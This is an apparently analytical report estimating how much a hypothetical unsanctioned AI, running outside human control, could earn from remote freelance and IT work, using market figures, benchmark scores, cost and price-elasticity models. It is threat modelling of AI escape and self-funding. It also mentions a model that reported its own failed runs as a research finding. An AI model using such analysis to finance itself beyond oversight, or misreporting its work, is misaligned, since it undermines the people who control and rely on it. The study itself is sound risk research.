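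One way to avoid double counting is to start with the narrowest market and add only the part of each larger total that is new. IT staffing contributes its full $128 billion, and IT services adds $1,429 billion, which is its $1,557 billion total minus staffing. This may subtract too much, because Gartner probably doesn't count every staffing contract as a service, but the error can't exceed about 8% of the IT services total.

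The simplest correction for exports is to subtract the $1.22 trillion of computer services, most of which Gartner's total should already cover. That leaves $4.04 trillion. Employees' pay overlaps with everything else, since outsourcing companies and agencies pay wages out of what their clients pay them. No figures are available to subtract this overlap cleanly, but it matters little if the open share of wages is close to zero.

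### How suppliers win contracts

Suppose a hospital group wants to replace its appointment system for $2 million. Its purchasing rules probably require several written bids, and staff will call each bidder's previous clients. The lawyers will want a registered company, proof of insurance and a clause making the supplier pay if patient data leaks. The security team will send a long questionnaire and may ask for an outside audit and background checks on anyone with access to the data. The supplier will then spend months meeting with doctors and receptionists about what the system should do.

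These checks have little to do with programming ability. A brilliant programmer with no company, insurance or past clients would fail most of them. With an unsanctioned AI, the hospital would also have no legal person to sue.

Liability may be getting more important. *IT Staffing* finds that growth is moving toward "statement-of-work" contracts, in which the supplier takes on more of the risk that a project fails. Only a supplier with assets and a legal identity can credibly take on that risk.

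Established companies also hold most of the business. The US market for temporary IT staff was worth $38.5 billion in 2024, and about 73% of that went to 57 firms that each earned more than $100 million from it, according to Insight Global (2025), itself one of the 57. Smaller agencies shared the other $10 billion or so. Applicants to a small agency must still pass an interview and an identity check, and usually a second interview with the client.

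An AI that disclosed it was an AI would meet resistance even where little paperwork was required. When Upwork asked US hiring managers in October 2025 how they wanted to use AI, over 90% preferred to keep a human in control or have one approve the output, and no more than 5% preferred full autonomy. Upwork makes its money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in that answer, and opinions may have changed since. But the result suggests that much of the demand for finished work still depends on having a person who is accountable for it.

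Small jobs need far less of this. Typically, a business owner spends a few hundred or a few thousand dollars of the business's money on a job. The buyer can judge the result by looking at it or trying it out, as with a translated brochure, a logo, a spreadsheet macro or a simple website. The seller never touches customer data or a system that the business depends on. If the work is bad, the buyer loses a deposit and a week. But even a small contract can be closed, as with bookkeeping for a corner shop, because the bookkeeper sees the bank account.

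### Estimating the open shares

Nobody publishes the fraction of contracts that a stranger could have won, so the open shares below are judgements. They err on the high side where the evidence is thin, because the purpose is to find a ceiling.

For freelance platforms, it seems reasonable to count 50% of spending as open to an AI, with a range of 30% to 70%. The rest goes to freelancers the client has hired before, to workers on a company's payroll, and to jobs where the client requires a long record of good reviews. That last barrier may be getting lower. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Siddiq and Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, a freelancer's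 profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

A 7.8% fall still leaves most of the advantage of a good record. The freelancers in the study had completed an average of 46 contracts, so the results are weak evidence of how a complete newcomer would do.

Microtasks and paid work on training data get 10% (range 5% to 20%) because many buyers pay specifically for a human's answer.

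Small contracts that clients make directly with a seller are the hardest to estimate, because they appear in no platform's accounts and few surveys. According to US Census Bureau figures, businesses without employees in professional, scientific and technical services, including lawyers, photographers and consultants, take in something like $200 billion a year. If a quarter of that pays for digital work that someone could do remotely, and the United States is a third of the world market, direct contracts come to $150 billion worldwide. Some freelancers earn part of this through platforms, so subtracting the platforms' $10 billion leaves $140 billion. Most of it goes to people the client knows or a friend recommended. An open share of 10%, with a range of 5% to 20%, allows for clients who search the web or answer an email from a stranger.

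For IT staffing, 2% is a generous middle figure, given the interviews and identity checks, and the range runs from 0.5% to 5%.

For other IT services, the sizes of the firms that win the work are a rough guide to how much of it an unknown seller could compete for. The WTO estimated that companies with 250 or more employees had about 90% of the European Union's exports of "AI-enabled" services (those produced with the help of AI) in 2024, while companies with 10 to 49 employees had between 1.3% and 2.5%, depending on the sector. The estimate is experimental and leaves out firms with fewer than ten people, which probably do better at home than abroad. Even so, if established small firms win only a few percent, an unknown seller could compete for less. A share of 0.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 1.5%, seems about right.

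The other digitally delivered exports are mostly closed to unknown sellers, because they can't sell insurance or banking, and payments between subsidiaries of one company never reach the market. Some translation, design and research is open, but the estimate for small contracts already covers much of it. That leaves perhaps 0.1%, with a range of 0.02% to 0.3%.

The open share of wages is zero in the low and middle estimates because employers have to know whom they are putting on the payroll. North Korean workers have taken remote payroll jobs under false identities, so the share is 0.02% in the high estimate. That is $4 billion, or 40,000 jobs at $100,000 each.

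Small errors in the smallest shares have a large effect on the total. Raising the open share of IT services by one percentage point would add $14 billion, more than clients spend on all freelance platforms. The low and high totals in the table are more extreme than the evidence requires, because each is calculated as if every judgement were wrong in the same direction.

| Market, after removing overlaps | Yearly spending | Open share (range) | Open spending (range) |
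|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance platforms | $10 billion | 50% (30–70%) | $5 billion ($3–7 billion) |
| Microtasks and training data | $4.5 billion | 10% (5–20%) | $0.5 billion ($0.2–0.9 billion) |
| Small direct contracts | $140 billion | 10% (5–20%) | $14 billion ($7–28 billion) |
| IT staffing | $128 billion | 2% (0.5–5%) | $2.6 billion ($0.6–6.4 billion) |
| Other IT services | $1,429 billion | 0.5% (0.1–1.5%) | $7 billion ($1.4–21 billion) |
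| Other digitally delivered exports | $4,040 billion | 0.1% (0.02–0.3%) | $4 billion ($0.8–12 billion) |
| Pay in jobs that people could do remotely | about $20,000 billion | 0% (0–0.02%) | $0 ($0–4 billion) |
| Total open spending | | | about $33 billion ($13–80 billion) |

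## Discounting for what an AI can deliver and what delivery costs

A stranger could compete for roughly $33 billion of work a year, but an AI could earn only the part that pays for work it can finish to a client's standard. The highest published score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AIs on freelance projects, is 15.8%. On a test of shorter office tasks, AIs have matched or beaten professionals more than 70% of the time. The share an AI could deliver depends mostly on whether the open work is more like the freelance projects or the office tasks.

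### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how much paid freelance work AI agents could do from start to finish. They collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers recruited on Upwork. They then added a few dozen from elsewhere and discarded any that were incomplete or too hard to judge, which left 240.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. On average, the professionals took 28.9 hours and charged $632.60 per project. A few large projects pull both averages up, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

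The agent gets the brief and the files and has to finish without asking questions. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The index's standard is high in one respect, because the freelancers had completed an average of 89 jobs on Upwork. A client who wants a $30 logo might accept worse work. But evaluators spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison, and a client who uses a floor plan for months may find faults the evaluators missed.

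The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They also excluded work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and open-ended contracts that run for months. Mobile apps and back-end programming are missing because evaluators couldn't easily inspect them in a web browser. Content writing is missing because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little.

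These exclusions bias the result in both directions. Real jobs often involve client contact, which probably makes them harder for an AI than the test projects. But models are unusually good at writing and programming, and the index has little of either. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that Upwork's jobs lean more toward software than a count of its categories suggests.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

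When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects (2.5%). Across all agents, evaluators rated 45.6% of deliverables as poor quality and 35.7% as incomplete. Some agents submitted eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026 the best score was more than six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% early that month. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The two scores correspond to 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so about three of the remaining 22 projects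 must have passed.

Some of the improvement came from better working conditions. The first tests generally gave agents an hour and at most $30 of computing per project. In 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI also criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. An unsanctioned AI could work this way too, so the higher score is the better guide to what it could sell.

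The sample of 240 projects is small enough that Fable 5 could easily have scored 12% or 21% on another 240 of the same kind.

The stronger models released since July, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, appear to have no published scores. The best score would reach about 24% in December 2026 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or about 39% if the odds of success (successes divided by failures) kept multiplying at the same rate. Neither projection is much use for estimating how an unsanctioned AI running on a weaker model would perform. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 1.25% on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, below several older systems.

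Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its pass mark until it agreed with human evaluators on four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two models it had never judged. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, 2.9 times the share that human evaluators passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the evaluators' share.

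The judge failed because checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this, and today's agents are poor at using such software. The judge did rank the AI models correctly, so it is useful for tracking progress. But using its scores to estimate the deliverable share for these AI models would give more than double the true figure.

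An AI seller would have the same trouble checking its own work, so it would sometimes deliver bad work believing it was good, and the client would find out.

### Projects and dollars

Mazeika and colleagues weight projects by price using "dollars earned", the total that the professionals charged for the projects the AI completed. All the projects with a recorded price were worth $143,991 in total.

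| Agent (2025) | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent's success rate was lower by value than by number of projects. Manus's six successful projects were worth about $287 each, less than half the average project value. If Fable 5 succeeded at similarly cheap projects, its 15.8% success rate by number would correspond to a deliverable share of about 7.6% by value.

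That discount may be out of date, and it rests on only six successes, so one $5,000 project would have changed it completely. The Center for AI Safety found that the newer models' success rates are the same or slightly higher on projects that take a professional longer. Longer projects generally cost more, so expensive work may no longer be harder for an AI than cheap work. The July results don't include dollars earned, and until someone publishes that figure, anything from 7% to 16% is a fair reading of Fable 5's score.

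Other evidence suggests that the work an AI can finish alone pays poorly. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites earlier Upwork research in which self-contained tasks done with AI became more common but lower-paying. Demand grew for complex work, including reviewing and correcting what AI produces.

### Tests with higher scores

Models do much better on several other tests of professional work, partly because the tasks are shorter and tidier, and partly because some of the scores don't measure finished jobs.

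Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Work by the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on a checklist for human employees. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

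A simple calculation shows how an AI can meet most requirements and still finish very little. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and the AI has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. To finish half of such jobs, it would need to meet each requirement 93% of the time. (In practice failures tend to cluster in the same jobs, so the fall is less steep.)

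Some of the mistakes would be hard for a client to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. But Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A trial that drops tasks once an AI can do them understates how much of the whole job the AI can deliver.

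*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the Remote Labor Index with OpenAI's GDPval and with APEX-Agents, from the training-data company Mercor. The table uses the paper's descriptions of the three benchmarks but gives the later score for the Remote Labor Index.

| Test | Work | Average time for a person | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | People compare it with the professional's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
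| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations | 7 hours | People compare it with a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI checks it against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |

GDPval measures whether a model can produce an office document as good as a professional's when the instructions contain everything it needs. A typical task is to write a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices. Graders don't know which version came from a model, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on a newer test of professional work. The 74% is GPT-5.2 Pro's score, and it counts the 14% of tasks that graders called a tie.

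APEX-Agents measures whether a model can find what it needs in a cluttered set of files and reach the right answer. In one task, the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folders also hold papers about an unrelated client. The tasks take people less time than GDPval's, but models score lower on them, probably because of the clutter and because Mercor revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

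None of these tests includes a client who changes the request or asks for another version, as happens in real jobs. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would show that AI is useful for isolated tasks, but not that it could replace whole jobs. Selling freelance work depends more on doing isolated tasks than on replacing whole jobs, so GDPval is more relevant here than to an estimate of how many employees AI could replace.

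A single model's scores vary just as widely. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 67.9% on its own index of professional tests, 55.3% on a test of legal research, and 6.7% on a test of legal work by agents. An estimate based on only one of these scores could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Test results also depend on which jobs are included. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test from Upwork, used 322 real jobs that clients had paid for, all simple and well defined, with a fixed price and a single delivery. A high score on it would be weak evidence that an AI could complete Upwork's larger contracts, and a low score on the Remote Labor Index is weak evidence that an AI couldn't do data entry.

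SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, was the first prominent test to put prices on this kind of work. It valued freelance programming tasks at what clients had actually paid, and its subtitle was about whether language models could earn $1 million. Its dollar totals, like those of Noever and McKee, were only a way of scoring the models. Programming agents have improved so much since then that its results are now mainly of historical interest.

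### Choosing a deliverable share

No single test covers all the work open to a stranger, so we divide the work into three kinds and use judgement to estimate each kind's share of open spending. Programming, data analysis, writing and translation probably account for about half. Design, video, audio and technical drawing may account for a quarter, and work that needs regular contact with a client or a team for another quarter.

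| Kind of work | Part of open spending | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, data, writing, translation | 50% | 16% | 50% | 80% |
| Design, video, audio, drawing | 25% | 8% | 25% | 40% |
| Work with regular contact | 25% | 0% | 15% | 40% |
| Deliverable share | | 10% | 35% | 60% |

For programming and writing, the low figure assumes that an AI does no better than Fable 5 did on the Remote Labor Index, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. The middle figure is about halfway between the best scores on APEX-Agents and GDPval in February. The high figure is slightly above the GDPval score, because models have improved since February.

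For design and similar work, the low figure is Fable 5's score after the discount for cheap projects. The middle and high figures are close to the two projections for December 2026.

The figures for work with regular contact are guesses, since the Remote Labor Index excludes such work and in the other tests the AI gets only one set of instructions. Agents can answer messages and revise drafts, so a figure of zero is too low for most purposes. But a misunderstanding early in a long job can spoil weeks of work.

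The result depends far more on the success rates than on the proportions. Moving a tenth of open spending from programming and writing to work with regular contact would lower the middle share only from 35% to 31.5%. A figure for the dollars a current model earns could suddenly change the success rates.

### What an attempt costs

An AI also pays for its failures. If it attempts a fixed-price job and the client rejects the result, it has spent money on computing and earned nothing. *MarketBench* (2026), a paper on AI agents that bid for work, gives the lowest price at which an agent avoids a loss as the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Turned around, the same rule gives the acceptance rate needed to break even:

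$$p = \frac{c}{V}$$

where $c$ is the cost of an attempt and $V$ is the price of the job.

Fable 5 had a budget cap of $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, the AI would need clients to accept 24% of its work to break even at the mean price of $632.60, and 75% at the median price of $200. With Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, it would have to charge at least $949 per job, about 50% more than the professionals charged on average.

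Platform fees and unpaid bids raise the requirement further:

$$p = \frac{c + b}{(1 - t)V}$$

Here $t$ is the take rate and $b$ is any extra spending on bids for each job won. With a take rate of 20%, the break-even acceptance rate rises to 30% at the mean price and 94% at the median. That 20% already covers an average seller's bids. If a newcomer spent an extra $20 on bids for each job won, the break-even rate would rise to 34% at the mean price and 106% at the median. At the median price, the AI would then lose money even if clients accepted all its work.

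Fable 5's average cost per project was probably below the $150 cap, which the Center for AI Safety set high enough that most projects would finish without reaching it. In the first round of tests, the average attempt cost $2.34, or 8% of the $30 cap. The same fraction of $150 would be about $12, but Fable 5's true average was probably well above that because the second AI kept sending work back for revision.

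| Average cost of an attempt | Acceptance needed at $632.60, after a 20% fee | Acceptance needed at $200, after a 20% fee |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 30% | 94% |
| $50 | 10% | 31% |
| $12 | 2% | 8% |

An AI with Fable 5's success rate that took jobs at random would break even at the mean price if an average attempt cost $80. If it succeeded mostly at cheaper jobs, as the 2025 agents did, an attempt would have to cost less for it to break even.

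A sensible seller would choose its jobs selectively, which can raise its profit without changing how much work it can deliver. Suppose an AI attempts all 240 projects in the index, at a cost of $150 each, and completes 38 of them, worth the average price. It spends $36,000 and receives $19,200 after fees, so it loses $16,800. If it can identify and skip 120 of the projects it would fail, it spends $18,000 and still receives $19,200, for a profit of $1,200.

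An AI could easily rule out some whole categories of work. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and playtesting real-time games as work that current models can't do, and coding and digital art as work that they sometimes finish in minutes. Judging which jobs within a category are worth attempting is harder, and the automated judge's mistakes suggest that models overrate work like their own.

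Costs also depend on the size of the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test called MirrorCode, in which AIs rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. On one of the largest tasks, a single run took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch estimates that the hardest programs in the test would take an engineer weeks to months, so $2,600 could be well below the engineer's pay. But an AI that fails after 19 days has spent as much as it would earn from several ordinary projects.

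Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, an attempt that cost $150 in July 2026 would cost about $12 a year later. The newest models can still be expensive, as the higher cap for Fable 5 shows, but cheaper ones catch up. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter, reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by more than 100 points on a version of GDPval and cost $2.03 per question on a general test, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

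All these costs are based on the prices developers charge customers. An unsanctioned AI running its own copy of a model would instead pay to rent chips, and its costs could be higher or lower depending on how fully it used the chips.

The client has costs as well. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, notes that the return from using an agent depends on the time people spend describing, checking and revising the work. If a client's time is worth $40 an hour, spending two hours checking a $200 job brings its price to $280 in effect. Work from a human freelancer with a good record needs less checking, so an AI with no record would have to charge less to be equally attractive.

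To estimate a margin from these figures, suppose a typical job pays $400, between the median and the mean, and the AI avoids the work it does worst.

| | High cost | Middle | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of an attempt | $150 | $50 | $12 |
| Attempts that clients accept | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Computing cost per accepted job | $300 | $100 | $15 |
| Platform fee, including ordinary bids | $80 | $80 | $80 |
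| Left from a $400 job | $20 | $220 | $305 |
| Margin | 5% | 55% | 76% |

In the middle case, the AI keeps a little over half of what clients pay it. In the high-cost case, it keeps almost nothing, and a price cut of just over 6% would eliminate the profit.

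## Allowing for falling prices and rival sellers

A seller that adds a lot of cheap work to a market can push down the price of everything it sells. In the high-cost case, a 6% fall in prices would eliminate the seller's profit, but under ordinary assumptions it would need about 12% of the market to cause that fall alone. Prices are more likely to fall because other sellers also have AI and clients can use it without hiring anyone.

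### How total spending responds to price

The elasticity of demand, written *e*, is the percentage by which clients increase the amount of work they buy when the price falls by one percent. If *e* is the same at every price, the quantity bought (*Q*) and total spending (*PQ*) depend on the price (*P*) like this:

$$Q = A P^{-e} \qquad\qquad PQ = A P^{1-e}$$

Here *A* is a constant that sets the size of the market. Suppose the price halves. If *e* is 0.5, clients buy 41% more work and total spending falls by 29%. If *e* is 1, they buy twice as much and spend the same. If *e* is 2, they buy four times as much and spend twice as much.

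The right elasticity depends on the type of work. A restaurant that needs a logo won't buy a second one just because logos get cheaper, but a museum with 40,000 untranslated catalogue entries might translate them all if the price fell far enough. Demand for software could plausibly follow either pattern. An elasticity of 1 is a convenient middle value rather than a measurement.

### What one seller's growth does to the price

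Suppose one seller does a share *s* of all the work in a market, and the price falls by one percent. Clients order *e* percent more. Other sellers offer *f* percent less, where *f* is their elasticity of supply, because some of them find better uses for their time. The large seller can pick up both the new orders and the ones its rivals have given up. As a percentage of the whole market, that comes to *e* + *f*(1 − *s*). Dividing by *s* turns it into a percentage of the seller's own sales:

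$$\text{elasticity facing the seller} = \frac{e + f(1-s)}{s}$$

If *e* and *f* are both 1, the answer is 39 for a seller with 5% of the market and 3 for a seller with 50%. So the price would fall by about 1% if the smaller seller increased its sales by 39%, or if the larger one increased its sales by just 3%.

The price factor has to cover the whole fall since the seller arrived. Call it *p*. After entry, clients buy $p^{-e}$ times as much work as before, and the other sellers supply $p^{f}$ times as much as before. The others' share of the market is therefore $p^{e+f}$, which must equal 1 − *s*. Solving for *p* gives

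$$p = (1-s)^{1/(e+f)}$$

| Seller's share | Elasticity it faces (*e* = *f* = 1) | Price factor (*e* = *f* = 1) | Price factor if clients and rivals respond weakly (*e* = *f* = 0.5) | Price factor if rivals respond strongly (*e* = 1, *f* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 199 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 5% | 39 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 19 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 9 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
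| 50% | 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The seller barely moves the price under any of these assumptions if its share of the market is only a few percent. In the opening section's invented example, taking half the market cut prices by 70%, which would require *e* and *f* to add up to less than 0.6.

The formula for gross income holds the amount of work fixed, so it understates what a large seller would earn. Take a market of 1,000 jobs at $400 each, with *e* and *f* both equal to 1. An AI that takes half of it pushes the price down to about $283. Clients then order 1,414 jobs, and the AI does 707 of them for $200,000, which is half of what clients spent before. Multiplying half of the original 1,000 jobs by the new price gives only $141,000. (The AI also pays to complete 707 jobs instead of 500, so the extra orders help its profit less than its income.)

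How far prices fall also depends on whether the work an AI can deliver is a separate market from other work. An AI that can deliver 35% of open work and wins half of that has 17.5% of all open work. If freelancers move easily between the work it can deliver and other work, the price of all open work falls by about 9%. If they can't, the price of the work it can deliver falls by 29%.

A profit-seeking seller would stop growing when one more job added more to its costs than to its revenue. Each extra job adds slightly less revenue than its price, because it also lowers the price of the seller's other jobs. With *e* and *f* equal to 1 and a 20% platform fee, an AI that spends $300 on computing per accepted job would make the most profit at about 6% of the market and would lose money beyond 12%. If it spent $100 per accepted job, its profit would keep rising until it had nearly two thirds of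 the market. So an AI with moderate costs could grow very large before its effect on prices gave it a reason to stop.

The ruble's collapse provides some evidence on how prices respond to new sellers. In early 2014 a dollar cost about 33 rubles, and a year later it cost about 63. Horton (2021), in *The Ruble Collapse in an Online Marketplace*, studied a large freelance site that pays in dollars, which were suddenly worth almost twice as much to people living in Russia. The number of Russians applying for jobs in the second week of January rose from 623 in 2014 to 1,480 in 2015. Their share of hired workers rose from 1.4% to 2.4%.

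Horton compared Russian workers with workers from other countries and found that a 10% rise in the dollar led Russians to send 14% more applications. The rise lowered the average wage of Russians already on the site by only about 0.3%. Most of the extra work came from people who hadn't been active before, since those already working added few hours.

The result agrees with the formula but hardly tests it, because gaining one percentage point of the market should lower prices by only about half a percent when *e* and *f* are both 1, which would be hard to detect. Horton's finding that sellers respond strongly to pay is more useful here. The 14% figure suggests an *f* of at least 1, and Horton thinks the supply of freelancers may be close to flat, so that a small change in pay brings in or drives out many of them. If *f* were 5, an AI could take half the market and lower prices by only 11%.

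But the ruble's collapse drew freelancers into the market, and they may not leave as readily when a large AI seller pushes prices down. Those with no better job available may accept lower pay instead. In that case *f* would be smaller than Horton's evidence suggests, and prices would fall further.

### Everyone else's AI

Other people's AI probably matters far more, because it lowers prices whether or not an unsanctioned AI enters the market. Freelancers use the same kinds of models, licensed companies sell AI agents, and clients can run a model themselves. Suppose an AI needs two attempts, at $50 each, to do the $400 job acceptably. A client who uses the model directly pays $100 for computing and perhaps spends an extra hour, worth $40, writing instructions and discarding the failed attempt. The client has to check the finished work either way, so there is no reason to pay a seller more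 than $140. At that price, the unsanctioned AI pays a $28 platform fee and $100 for computing, and keeps $12 instead of $220. Its own growth wouldn't push the price much lower, since clients could already get the work for $140, but it would earn only $120,000 from 10,000 such jobs.

### Freelance work since ChatGPT

Evidence shows that clients have bought less of the work that language models do well, and the decline has grown over time. There is less evidence on prices.

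Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared people in exposed occupations, such as copyediting and proofreading, with people in occupations that early AI tools barely affected, such as data entry and video editing. This comparison removes the effect of changes that hit both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report that freelancers in the exposed group got about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less.

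Earnings fell more than the number of contracts, so these freelancers earned roughly 3% less per contract. Prices may have fallen, but the jobs may also have been smaller or taken fewer hours.

Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for designers after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022, and found effects of the same size. A coincidence is less likely because these tools came out at a different time and affected different people. Within an occupation, freelancers with the best records lost the most work. The data cover only the first six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing when the data ended.

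Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted job posts instead of contracts in *Who Is AI Replacing?* and found a much larger effect. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The sample contained 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

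A 21% fall in job posts and a 2% fall in contracts per freelancer can both be right. Many posts never lead to a hire, so clients may have stopped posting the jobs they were least likely to fill. The two studies also used different comparison groups. The automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and better paid, which raises average pay per job even if nobody pays more for the same work. Average pay is therefore a poor guide to the price factor.

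The longest record comes from Siddiq and Zhang (2026), *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, the working paper that found that a freelancer's track record had become slightly less useful for predicting who gets hired. They scored each line of work's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less, without loss of quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They compared how demand changed after ChatGPT appeared in lines of work with different levels of exposure.

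Contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work, and the gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters of the study, which ended in March 2026. Clients also shifted toward cheaper freelancers. Before ChatGPT, the more expensive half of freelancers got more work than the cheaper half. In the last four quarters, that advantage had shrunk by 7.9% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Over the whole period, the shift was smaller and could have been chance.

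When buyers move toward cheaper sellers, a newcomer willing to undercut everyone is more likely to win work. Established freelancers also have a reason to lower their own rates.

Siddiq and Zhang can't say how far freelancers have cut their rates, because they recorded posted rates only once, in March 2026. A freelancer who cut their rate in 2024 looks as if they had always charged less. They also counted contracts without weighting them by value, and left out freelancers who had closed their accounts, which probably makes the fall in demand look smaller than it was. Because they compared exposed work with unexposed work, a loss that hit all of Upwork equally wouldn't show up.

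A study that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026 gives more direct evidence on prices. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that AI-related projects on Upwork have larger budgets and involve more work. The Indian business site Makhana Mornings gives the numbers in *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related posts than for other posts in the same line of work and the same month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than other hourly contracts.

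The larger budgets seem to come mostly from more hours and hardly at all from higher hourly rates. This is an inference, because hourly and fixed-price contracts are separate samples. The data also run only to April 2026 and compare two kinds of work, so they can't show whether rates in general have risen or fallen.

Upwork's older *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* reports that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others. Most of that gap probably arises because AI-related jobs are more common in fields that already pay well, such as programming. The difference in hourly rates is small when jobs are compared within the same field, so an AI seller couldn't expect to charge 40% more just by offering AI-related services.

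### Why Upwork and Fiverr are shrinking

The simplest explanation for the platforms' decline is that clients now use AI for small jobs they used to order. When Fiverr cut its 2026 revenue forecast in July, its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, said AI was absorbing "high-volume, low-value, transactional tasks", according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). Fiverr now expects revenue to fall by 14% to 17% for the year.

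Upwork's losses are also concentrated in small jobs. Its managers told investors early in 2026 that AI was clearly hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to a review of the platforms' figures by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (October 2026). Entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, against 19.1% for all posts.

The data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork job posts from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories. Posts fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. Such a broad decline suggests that studies comparing AI-exposed work with unexposed work understate the damage.

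Upwork's own accounts are consistent with this. Its volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 10% lower than a year earlier, while the average volume per contract was 9% higher, which implies that the number of contracts fell by about 18%. As with spending per client, the average may have risen only because the smallest jobs disappeared.

Lost web traffic is another cause. Upwork says that people increasingly ask AI assistants for recommendations instead of using ordinary search engines, which used to send it clients. Traffic to Fiverr has slowed too. Which cause is larger affects the ceiling. When a client translates a brochure with a chatbot, no seller earns the translation fee. A client who never finds Upwork may instead hire a designer through a friend, so the money still goes to a designer, but an unknown seller has less chance of earning it.

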